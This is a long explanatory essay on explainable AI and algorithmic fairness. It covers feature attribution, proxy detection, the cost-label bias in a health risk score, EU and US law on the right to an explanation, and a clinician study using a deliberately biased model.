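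Their own contribution starts with a formula. Code the two decisions as +1 and −1, assume independent features, and let f_K(x) be the average decision among inputs that share x's values on K. Then

global relevance of K = ½ + ½ × average of f_K(x)²

For the product model, f_K is zero everywhere if K contains only one feature, so the relevance is ½, the same as with no features. With both features, the relevance is 1. A greedy search therefore has no basis for adding the first feature. Koriche and Bounia instead break f into components that each involve a particular combination of features, and look for the large ones. With high probability, their algorithm returns a set of k features whose relevance is within a chosen ε of the best. The running time grows moderately with the total number of features but very steeply with k.

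They built artificial targets in which one decoy feature helps on its own and the others help only together. Their method found the right set in all 40 runs, while greedy search chose the decoy and got stuck in 28 of the 30 runs with sets of three or more features. On neural networks trained on nine ordinary datasets, greedy search did almost as well as their method. Their method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search in 211, but greedy search was never more than 0.018 below the best relevance. Greedy search also finished in a fraction of a second, while their method took between 4 and 41 minutes for five features on the datasets reported in detail.

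The guarantee was weak in these experiments because ε was 0.35, while the scale it applies to runs only from 0.5 to 1. The assumption that features are independent is a bigger problem. For a network trained on COMPAS records, the three best facts were whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences and belongs to the under-25 age category. Treating these features as independent allows for people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the relevance score includes the network's predictions for them.

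### Back to one case

When someone asks about their own case, an organisation often has only a global or regional summary to offer, and even local explanations depend partly on other people in the population. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for models that apply different formulas in different regions. Suppose a lender scores homeowners on savings and tenants on income, each +1 if high and −1 if low, and that housing status, savings and income are independent and evenly split. A homeowner with high savings and a high income scores 1. SHAP attributes 0.75 of this to her savings and 0.25 to her income, though no change in her income could affect her score, because it compares her with tenants.

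Their method, R-LOCO, works from global to local explanations. It trains one model on all the features, then retrains it with each feature left out in turn, and records how much worse each case's prediction becomes. It then groups cases with similar losses and gives every member the group's average. In the lending example, the homeowner's income would rightly get an importance of zero. But like other methods that retrain the model, R-LOCO may not describe the deployed one.

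Importance also has no sign, so grouping cases by importance cannot recover the direction of a feature's effect. In the product model, removing either feature makes the outcome unpredictable in all four cases, so R-LOCO would put all four in one group and give both features the same importance everywhere. Raising x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the output when x₂ is +1 and lowers it when x₂ is −1, yet the cases (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) receive the same explanation. REPID separates these two cases by splitting on x₂, but each resulting explanation holds only within its region.

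## Can the analysis of features or of groups show that a model is fair?

Auditors use both kinds of analysis to look for discrimination. In a feature-level analysis, they test whether a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes. In a subgroup-level analysis, they test whether results differ between groups of people. The result of one does not imply the result of the other, as two small examples show.

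### A postcode and a test score

Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in one postcode and refuses everyone else. Ninety percent of group A and 10 percent of group B live in that postcode. Group membership is not an input, so changing an applicant's recorded group cannot change the decision, and the marginal Shapley value of group membership is exactly zero. Yet the lender approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

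Suppose a college admits anyone whose ability is at least 60, but its test understates ability by 10 points for everyone in group B. Its model adds 10 points to their scores. If the groups are of equal size, group membership has a Shapley value of +5 for each applicant from B and −5 for each applicant from A, so the attributions show that the model uses it. But the corrected score equals true ability for everyone, and the model makes no errors in either group. Without the group input, the college would wrongly reject every member of B whose ability is at least 60 but below 70.

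| Does changing the recorded group change the output? | Do results differ between groups? | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A lender uses only repayment history, which is similar in both groups | Check the recorded outcomes, and look for smaller groups that the comparison missed |
| No | Yes | The postcode lender | Find the features behind the gap and ask whether the lender can justify them |
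| Yes | No | The corrected test | Check the evidence for the correction, and whether the law permits it |
| Yes | Yes | A lender deducts points from group B for no good reason | Demand a justification, and compare errors with and without the group input |

No row in the table shows whether a model is fair. The answer in the second column depends on the metric, and even the best possible model can have unequal error rates when groups differ in their mix of cases.

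Analyzing features and analyzing groups can also give conflicting results for trained models. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied language models that flag toxic comments. To make one model less sensitive to race, they trained it on extra copies of comments with the words for Black and white people swapped. Afterwards, swapping those words changed its output by 0.5 percentage points on average, down from 3.2. But the gap between the two groups in the share of toxic comments it missed grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

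*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a racial gap in the predictions of a neural network that made little direct use of race. In this network, trained on census records, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010. The demographic parity ratio by race was 0.564, where 1 would mean that the groups received the favourable prediction equally often. The paper concludes that race acts through correlated proxies. That is plausible, but the network could also produce these two figures by relying on features that differ between the groups for reasons a court or a critic would accept.

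### Dividing a gap among the features

Shapley values can connect the two analyses, because they add up to the difference between an output and the average. If φ_j is the value for feature j, then averaging within each group gives

average output in A − average output in B = Σ_j (average φ_j in A − average φ_j in B)

For the postcode lender, marginal values attribute the whole 80-point gap to the postcode. Conditional values would credit 0.2 of an approved group A applicant's result to group membership and 0.3 to the postcode, because knowing that someone belongs to A raises the expected approval rate from 50 to 90 percent. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that splitting credit between a protected attribute and its proxies can be technically correct and still mislead people about the source of discrimination.

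Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, develop the idea into a statistical test of whether a feature contributes differently to two groups' results. On census income data, they compared five rules for sharing credit among features, including the Shapley value. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men. They also explain why someone trying to close a gap needs to know whether a feature helps or hurts each group. If income raises acceptance for both sexes but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both worse off. Reducing the role of a feature that helps men and hurts women is a better option because it raises women's acceptance rate.

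Differences between groups in the contributions of individual features can also cancel out. A model might give group A 10 points more than group B for length of employment and 10 points less for savings, and the average scores would match. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), on medical images, measures how much of the difference in contributions cancels out. It treats this measure as a diagnostic, not a criterion of fairness, which seems right because the groups may really differ in employment and savings.

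### Looking for proxies

An analyst can test whether a feature stands in for group membership by trying to predict membership from it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for lenders; Sharma works at one, Upstart. The analyst divides the feature's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of group members, and calls the feature a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T. An average measure such as correlation could miss a feature that is "yes" for a few members of the group and for nobody else, but a flexible model could use that feature to single them out.

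A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. If a group makes up half of all applicants, a region in which 95 percent of people belong to it has raised the odds of membership 19 times. For a group that makes up 3 percent, reaching 95 percent means raising the odds about 614 times. Sharma therefore fixes the increase in the odds, B, and calculates the threshold from the group's overall share π:

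T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

In the postcode example, 90 percent of the residents belong to group A, so the odds of membership rise from 1 to 9 and B is 9. For a group that makes up 3 percent of applicants, a postcode where 22 percent of residents belong to the group would be equally strong evidence.

Testing features one at a time can miss combinations that reveal group membership. Suppose people belong to group A exactly when x₁ and x₂ in the product model are equal. Neither feature alone carries any information about the group, but the output x₁x₂ determines it completely. An auditor can check for such combinations by training a model to predict the group from all the inputs together. If the predictions are accurate, the deployed model could also reconstruct the group, but this test doesn't show whether it does.

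*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) shows how to efficiently find a component of a linear regression model that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the output. The analyst can exempt an input as a "business necessity".

Other researchers define proxies by causal paths. A path might run from group membership to postcode, for instance because of past housing discrimination, and then from postcode to the decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a model as free of discrimination through postcode if the distribution of its predictions would be the same whichever postcode everyone was given. The postcode lender fails this test because it would approve everyone if they were given one postcode and nobody if they were given another.

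The data usually cannot show which diagram is correct. Several causal models can fit the same data, so the analyst also needs experiments and expert knowledge (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long road to fairer algorithms*). Even with the right diagram, someone has to decide which paths are objectionable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* describes a proxy as a variable influenced by the protected attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) likewise relies on a separate "normative judgment" about which detected uses of proxies are inappropriate.

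Sharma's threshold has the same gap. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, but US lenders accept them, and Sharma suggests using accepted features like these as reference points when choosing B. Lenders can also adjust a proxy instead of dropping it. Length of credit history can reveal age, for example, but a lender could cap it at some number of years and keep part of its predictive value. Sharma generalises this by training a second model to correct the proxy feature. On synthetic and public data, models with the corrected features predicted better than models that left the proxies out.

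### How well do attributions detect discrimination?

Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of attribution methods on this question. They swapped the words that identify a group, measured how much each toxicity prediction changed, and checked whether the attributions for those words were larger when the prediction changed more. For the best variants, they reliably were. In one comparison, they split 4,000 predictions in half by the size of a gradient-based attribution. Swapping the words changed the output by an average of 5.02 points in the half with larger attributions and 0.09 in the other half.

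The same attributions were poor at picking the fairest of several models. Swapping identity words in a few hundred validation comments and measuring how much each model's output changed predicted its sensitivity to those words in new comments better than the attributions did, and often took less computation. Neither the attributions nor the fairness measures from the validation comments predicted how models would rank on gaps in error rates between groups better than chance. Attributions were more useful in training, where penalising the model for relying on identity words often reduced these gaps with little loss of accuracy.

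Swapping words works only if the analyst knows which words to swap, so attributions have an advantage when nobody has thought of the proxy. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes an image classifier that consistently misclassified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Maps of the influential parts of each picture helped the researchers trace this bias to the necktie, which could be a proxy for gender.

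Retraining a model can swap the ranks of strongly correlated features, so an auditor's finding about one version may not hold for the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that when a proxy and a legitimate feature, such as postcode and income, are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single model is as likely to rank one higher as the other. The result applies only to near ties. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped about half the time when the two features had equal effects, and never when the effects were 1.1 and 0.9.

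A developer can also deliberately hide discrimination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduces an attack that alters a discriminatory model so that SHAP or LIME shows the discriminatory feature as unimportant, although the model keeps making similar predictions by the same discriminatory procedure. The attack works because both methods rely on unrealistic inputs, on which the altered model can avoid discriminating. It would be harder to hide discrimination this way if the groups' actual results were compared.

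That comparison requires knowing each applicant's race, which lenders rarely record and often estimate from names and addresses. Suppose an auditor of the postcode lender assigns 20 percent of each group to the wrong group at random. The approval rates will appear to be 74 and 26 percent, a gap of 48 points instead of 80. If the auditor instead guesses each person's group from the postcode itself, the approval rates will appear to be 100 and 0 percent. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that misclassifying race tends to make disparities look smaller, even when the estimates are accurate overall. It also finds that errors linked to geography and income can create signs of unfairness that do not come from discrimination.

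### Which inputs, or whose errors?

People disagree about what fairness is, so better measurement would not settle whether a model is fair. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi et al., 2025) distinguishes procedural fairness, which concerns how a model reaches its decisions and which inputs it uses, from distributive fairness, which concerns the outcomes.

The best argument for judging inputs starts from what an institution owes an individual. An applicant can reasonably object to a refusal based on something she did not choose, that the lender measured badly, that is private, or that has no causal link to repayment. Her objection stands even if her group gets equal results. The postcode lender could also equalise its two approval rates by refusing eight out of nine of the group A applicants it now approves, which would help nobody in group B.

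Those who judge a model by its errors reply that a creditworthy person who is refused loses the same loan whichever inputs the lender used. Removing an input may not even remove its influence, since a retrained model can rely more on correlated features, which Papanikou and colleagues call induced discrimination. The remaining inputs can also reflect bias, and excluding all those that do could leave no data. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole model that excludes ethnicity but uses the number of previous offences, which may itself reflect biased policing.

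Banning only the group input would permit the postcode lender and forbid the corrected test, which is hard to defend. Supporters of the input view can extend the ban to proxies, but they must then explain why a credit score is acceptable and a postcode is not. The usual answer is that credit scores predict repayment, which is a claim about outcomes. Supporters of the outcome view have a similar problem, because they must choose a metric and decide which differences between groups justify a gap.

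Part of the dispute is factual, because the corrected test is fair only if the original test understates group B's ability by 10 points. A similar correction has been disputed in medicine. Doctors long adjusted their interpretation of lung tests for race, and lung disease disproportionately went undiagnosed in Black patients. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race and ethnicity should no longer be used to interpret the tests.

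### Predicting the wrong thing

Both analyses usually accept the model's target as the thing that matters. If the target is a poor substitute for what matters, a model can pass both and still do harm. A well-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the model's scores, inputs and target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically, and others above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors for consideration.

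The model used insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's medical costs in the next. Race was not an input. The predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients, since those with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

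Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients' scores with their health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Predicting costs accurately therefore produced the bias. If one group's care costs $2,000 per condition and another's $1,500, a perfect cost model gives the same score to someone with three conditions in the first group and someone with four in the second.

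To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the simulated share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

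The researchers also trained three new models, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
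| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so an overall score did little to show how much the choice mattered. Yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the company to improve the product. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* still found no agreed quantitative method for routinely assessing whether deployed models would produce biased results.

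A comparison of racial groups exposed the fault because it used an outcome that the model had not been built to predict. Checking the model's predictions against costs for each group would have missed it, however large the sample. As with the selection bias that Pfohl and colleagues simulated, nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data alone. Counting chronic conditions is an imperfect remedy, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, and the sickest patients are not always those whom extra care would help most.

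## What explanation does the law require, and for whom?

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the cost model because they had a hospital's records on thousands of patients. Someone turned down by a model usually has only a refusal letter. The law determines what else that person can find out and what organisations must tell regulators and business customers.

The most relevant European laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over data about them, and the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, govern lending. Each duty in the table requires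 a different kind of evidence.

| Legal duty | Question the organisation must answer | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Is the system accurate enough for its purpose? | Aggregate metrics |
| Rules on discriminatory effects | Do results differ between groups, and is there a good reason? | Disaggregated evaluation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | How should a business customer interpret the outputs? | Metrics, group results and the general logic |
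| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How did the system use this person's data to reach this result? | The general logic and reasons for one decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What part did the system play in this decision? | An account of the whole decision, including any human's role |
| Regulation B | Why did the lender refuse this applicant? | Reasons for one decision |

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

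The leading European case on explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not work out from this how the company had calculated her score. Equal weighting explains very little. If four factors are each worth up to 25 points, a person who scores 25, 25, 25 and 0 gets the same total as one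 who scores 19, 19, 19 and 18, and neither can learn which factors lowered their score from being told that the factors were weighted equally.

That ruling became final, but the company gave CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and this time the judges saw clear signs that the company's information was untrue. The score it had sent her showed very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite. An expert appointed by the court said that CK needed at least:

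- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the ages that count as one band.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

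### What the Court of Justice decided

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars had long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held that it does, and that the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it gave (paragraph 57). Its main argument was that people cannot properly exercise their GDPR right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

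The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). The Court reached this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough (paragraph 59). The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it (paragraph 61).

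The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score, but the Court was more concerned that she understand it. In paragraph 62, it suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far changes to the personal data would have changed the result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal.

Paragraph 62 describes what a counterfactual explanation or a direct query provides. The company can change one item in CK's record, run the model again and report whether she would have passed. The impossibility theorems show that attribution scores may not answer this question. A single counterfactual also doesn't show how far a variation matters, so several runs over a range of values would fit the wording better. If the results showed that a man with the same record would have passed, CK would have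 grounds for a different complaint.

The word "actually" in paragraph 58 also matters for surrogate models. A short decision tree might reproduce the scores of most customers but not CK's. An explanation based on that tree would describe a procedure that the company had not applied to her. The judgment does not discuss fidelity, but a company that relies on a surrogate would be wise to check that it reproduces the model's score for the person who asked.

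The right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, which excludes many decisions. But a company cannot always avoid it by splitting the work with another company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

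### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a member state cannot settle the matter in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must follow a different procedure:

1. It gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court.
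2. The authority or court weighs the customer's rights against those of the company and any third parties, in the particular case.
3. It decides how much the customer may see, which can be all of the information or part of it.

This also partly solves the problem of false explanations. The Court did not say that CK must receive enough information to verify the company's account herself, but a judge who has the formula could ask an expert to run it on CK's record and compare the result with what the company told her.

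### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare in the instructions that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no minimum accuracy, and a buyer would learn little from a declared figure like RisCanvi's 71.5 percent without the base rate.

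Article 13 also requires the provider's instructions to describe known risks, help the deployer interpret the outputs and, where appropriate, report performance for the specific groups on whom the deployer will use the system. A bank that buys a credit model should therefore learn something about the model's general logic and its results for different groups. Article 13 does not give the bank's customers a right to these instructions.

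Article 86 is meant for those customers. A person significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all Annex III uses, and Agent Liability EU's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that it extends to decisions involving a human. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Article 86 probably matters most for decisions a person makes with a model's help.

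Decisions that a person makes using a model's score are harder to explain. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 40 out of 100, reads the file and refuses the loan. Even a perfect local explanation of the score would not show how the officer interpreted it, or whether a score of 60 would have led to approval. Running the model again cannot show this either, so the bank also needs a record of the officer's reasons.

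### Do these duties apply yet?

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment mainly delays the duties.

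It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 15. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

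Someone who invoked Article 86 today would therefore have an arguable claim at best. For a fully automated decision, the GDPR is the safer basis.

### Why a check for bias needs permission

One part of the amendment already applies. It makes an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. A lender has to know each customer's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing error rates by sex or age doesn't need this exception.

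The original AI Act made an exception for providers checking high-risk systems for bias. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the paragraph containing that exception with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. A recital to the regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from a service.

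The conditions are strict. An organisation may use the data only if:

- the check is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
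- its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions make good statistical practice harder. Pooling data from several hospitals or lenders would make results for small groups more reliable, but the ban on sharing makes this difficult and may also hinder outside auditors. Deleting the data protects people's privacy, but a retrained model can have new faults, and the organisation may then have to collect the data again.

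Article 4a also gives permission without creating a general duty. It states that deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, do not have to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning was common. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender scored, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness.

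The commentary does not prescribe one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender that scores applicants by adding up points for several factors may compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 55 | 40 |
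| Existing debt | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 170 | 155 |

Her largest shortfall against the average for all applicants is 25 points, on credit history. If she is compared with the average for those who just passed, her largest shortfall is on debt, also 25 points, and her time in the job is no disadvantage. The lender could lawfully put either reason first. Because the scorecard adds up points, these shortfalls are her Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the choice between the two averages is the choice of baseline.

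She can't tell from the reasons what would have been enough. Even if she recovered all 25 points on debt, she would have 145 and the lender would still refuse her. With the kind of statement the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, she would learn that she needed 30 more points and which changes would supply them. For a model with interactions, the lender also has to choose an attribution method, and the methods that Krishna and colleagues compared often differed on the top features.

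### Group results lose their force in federal credit law

A major revision of Regulation B in 2026 left the duty to give reasons in place. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, published the change on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects: disparate impact, discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

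Disparate impact is discrimination through a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. No other part of discrimination law calls as directly for comparing results across groups. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the regulator's first such reading of the Act in nearly 50 years. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

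The CFPB could once have demanded that the postcode lender justify its approval rates of 90 and 10 percent under this Act. On the new reading, someone would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their group, for instance by choosing the postcode in order to exclude group B. A group breakdown might help to prove that, but it would no longer be enough to start a case.

Courts may still reject the new reading, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls the outcome unclear. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd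 Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit.

US lenders face an obstacle similar to the one Article 4a addresses. Regulation B generally forbids them from asking about race, with exceptions such as home loans. This is one reason auditors often have to estimate applicants' race.

### Colorado replaces a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to inform

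Colorado moved in the same direction. Its 2024 law required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems but never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The sponsor of both laws called the first one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

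The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public services. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers tools that only assist a human. An organisation that makes an adverse decision with such a tool must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. On request, it must also name the tool and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data used. The person affected can have wrong data corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", ask a human to reconsider.

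The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output. The law does not expressly give the same information to the person affected, who might learn that the tool used bank records but not what in them counted against her. A borrower may learn more, because federal law already entitles her to specific reasons. A lender can use a single notice if it satisfies both laws. Organisations may withhold trade secrets as long as they say they are doing so, and they do not have to give the disputed information to a court first, as they would in Europe.

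The attorney general still has to finish detailed rules, which could fill some of these gaps. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses will see the final version only shortly before they must comply. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wants a delay of at least 12 months or another binding grace period.

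California's own rules take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the rules entitle people to learn how the system processed their information to produce its output, which is closer to the European right. However, they apply only when a business makes a decision without meaningful human involvement.

### Who has to do the work?

Critics object that a right to explanation leaves the work to the person with the least time, money and expertise. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that such rights could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people have remedies on paper that they are in no position to use. CK's case supports them. She won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. Few people would have persisted that long over a contract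 worth 120 euros a year.

Individual explanations are also a poor way to find patterns. The postcode lender could truthfully tell every refused applicant that the reason was her address, and none of them could tell from this that the lender refuses 90 percent of group B. A patient whom the health-cost model left out could learn that her predicted costs were too low, but not that the model underrates the needs of Black patients in general. Finding these patterns requires data on many people, which a regulator can demand but an applicant can't.

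Defenders can reply that some errors are visible only to the person concerned. No group comparison would show that a credit file contains a stranger's debt, but the borrower would recognise the mistake as soon as the lender cited the debt as a reason. One person's case can also help others. CK's lawsuit defeated the general trade-secret exemption in Austria and settled how courts across the European Union must read the GDPR. The Court's procedure also gives the hardest technical work to an authority or a judge.

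The two sides are compatible if the law provides both individual rights and duties to test the whole system. The critics' case is stronger now because those duties are missing or weakened in many places. The European Union has postponed most of its system-wide duties, the CFPB has dropped disparate impact, and Colorado has kept the notices but abandoned the duty to prevent discrimination. Colorado's law also gives individuals weak rights. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, points out that only the attorney general can enforce it. A Coloradan in CK's position could complain to the attorney general but could not sue the company under this law.

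## Do explanations help people notice a faulty model?

A right to an explanation is only useful if people can act on the explanation. Researchers have tested this by giving people a model with a known fault and checking whether an explanation helps them notice it. The results depend on the person's role. A developer has to decide whether to release or repair the model, and can run it on thousands of cases. A user, such as a doctor, has to decide whether to follow one output. A person affected by a decision has to decide whether to contest it, and usually knows only the outcome of their own case. Most experiments have studied users.

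### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The best-known experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested a suggestion in regulatory guidance that explanations could protect clinicians from a model's errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and a last one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A standard model made three of the six predictions, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind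 each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to undo the harm from the biased model.

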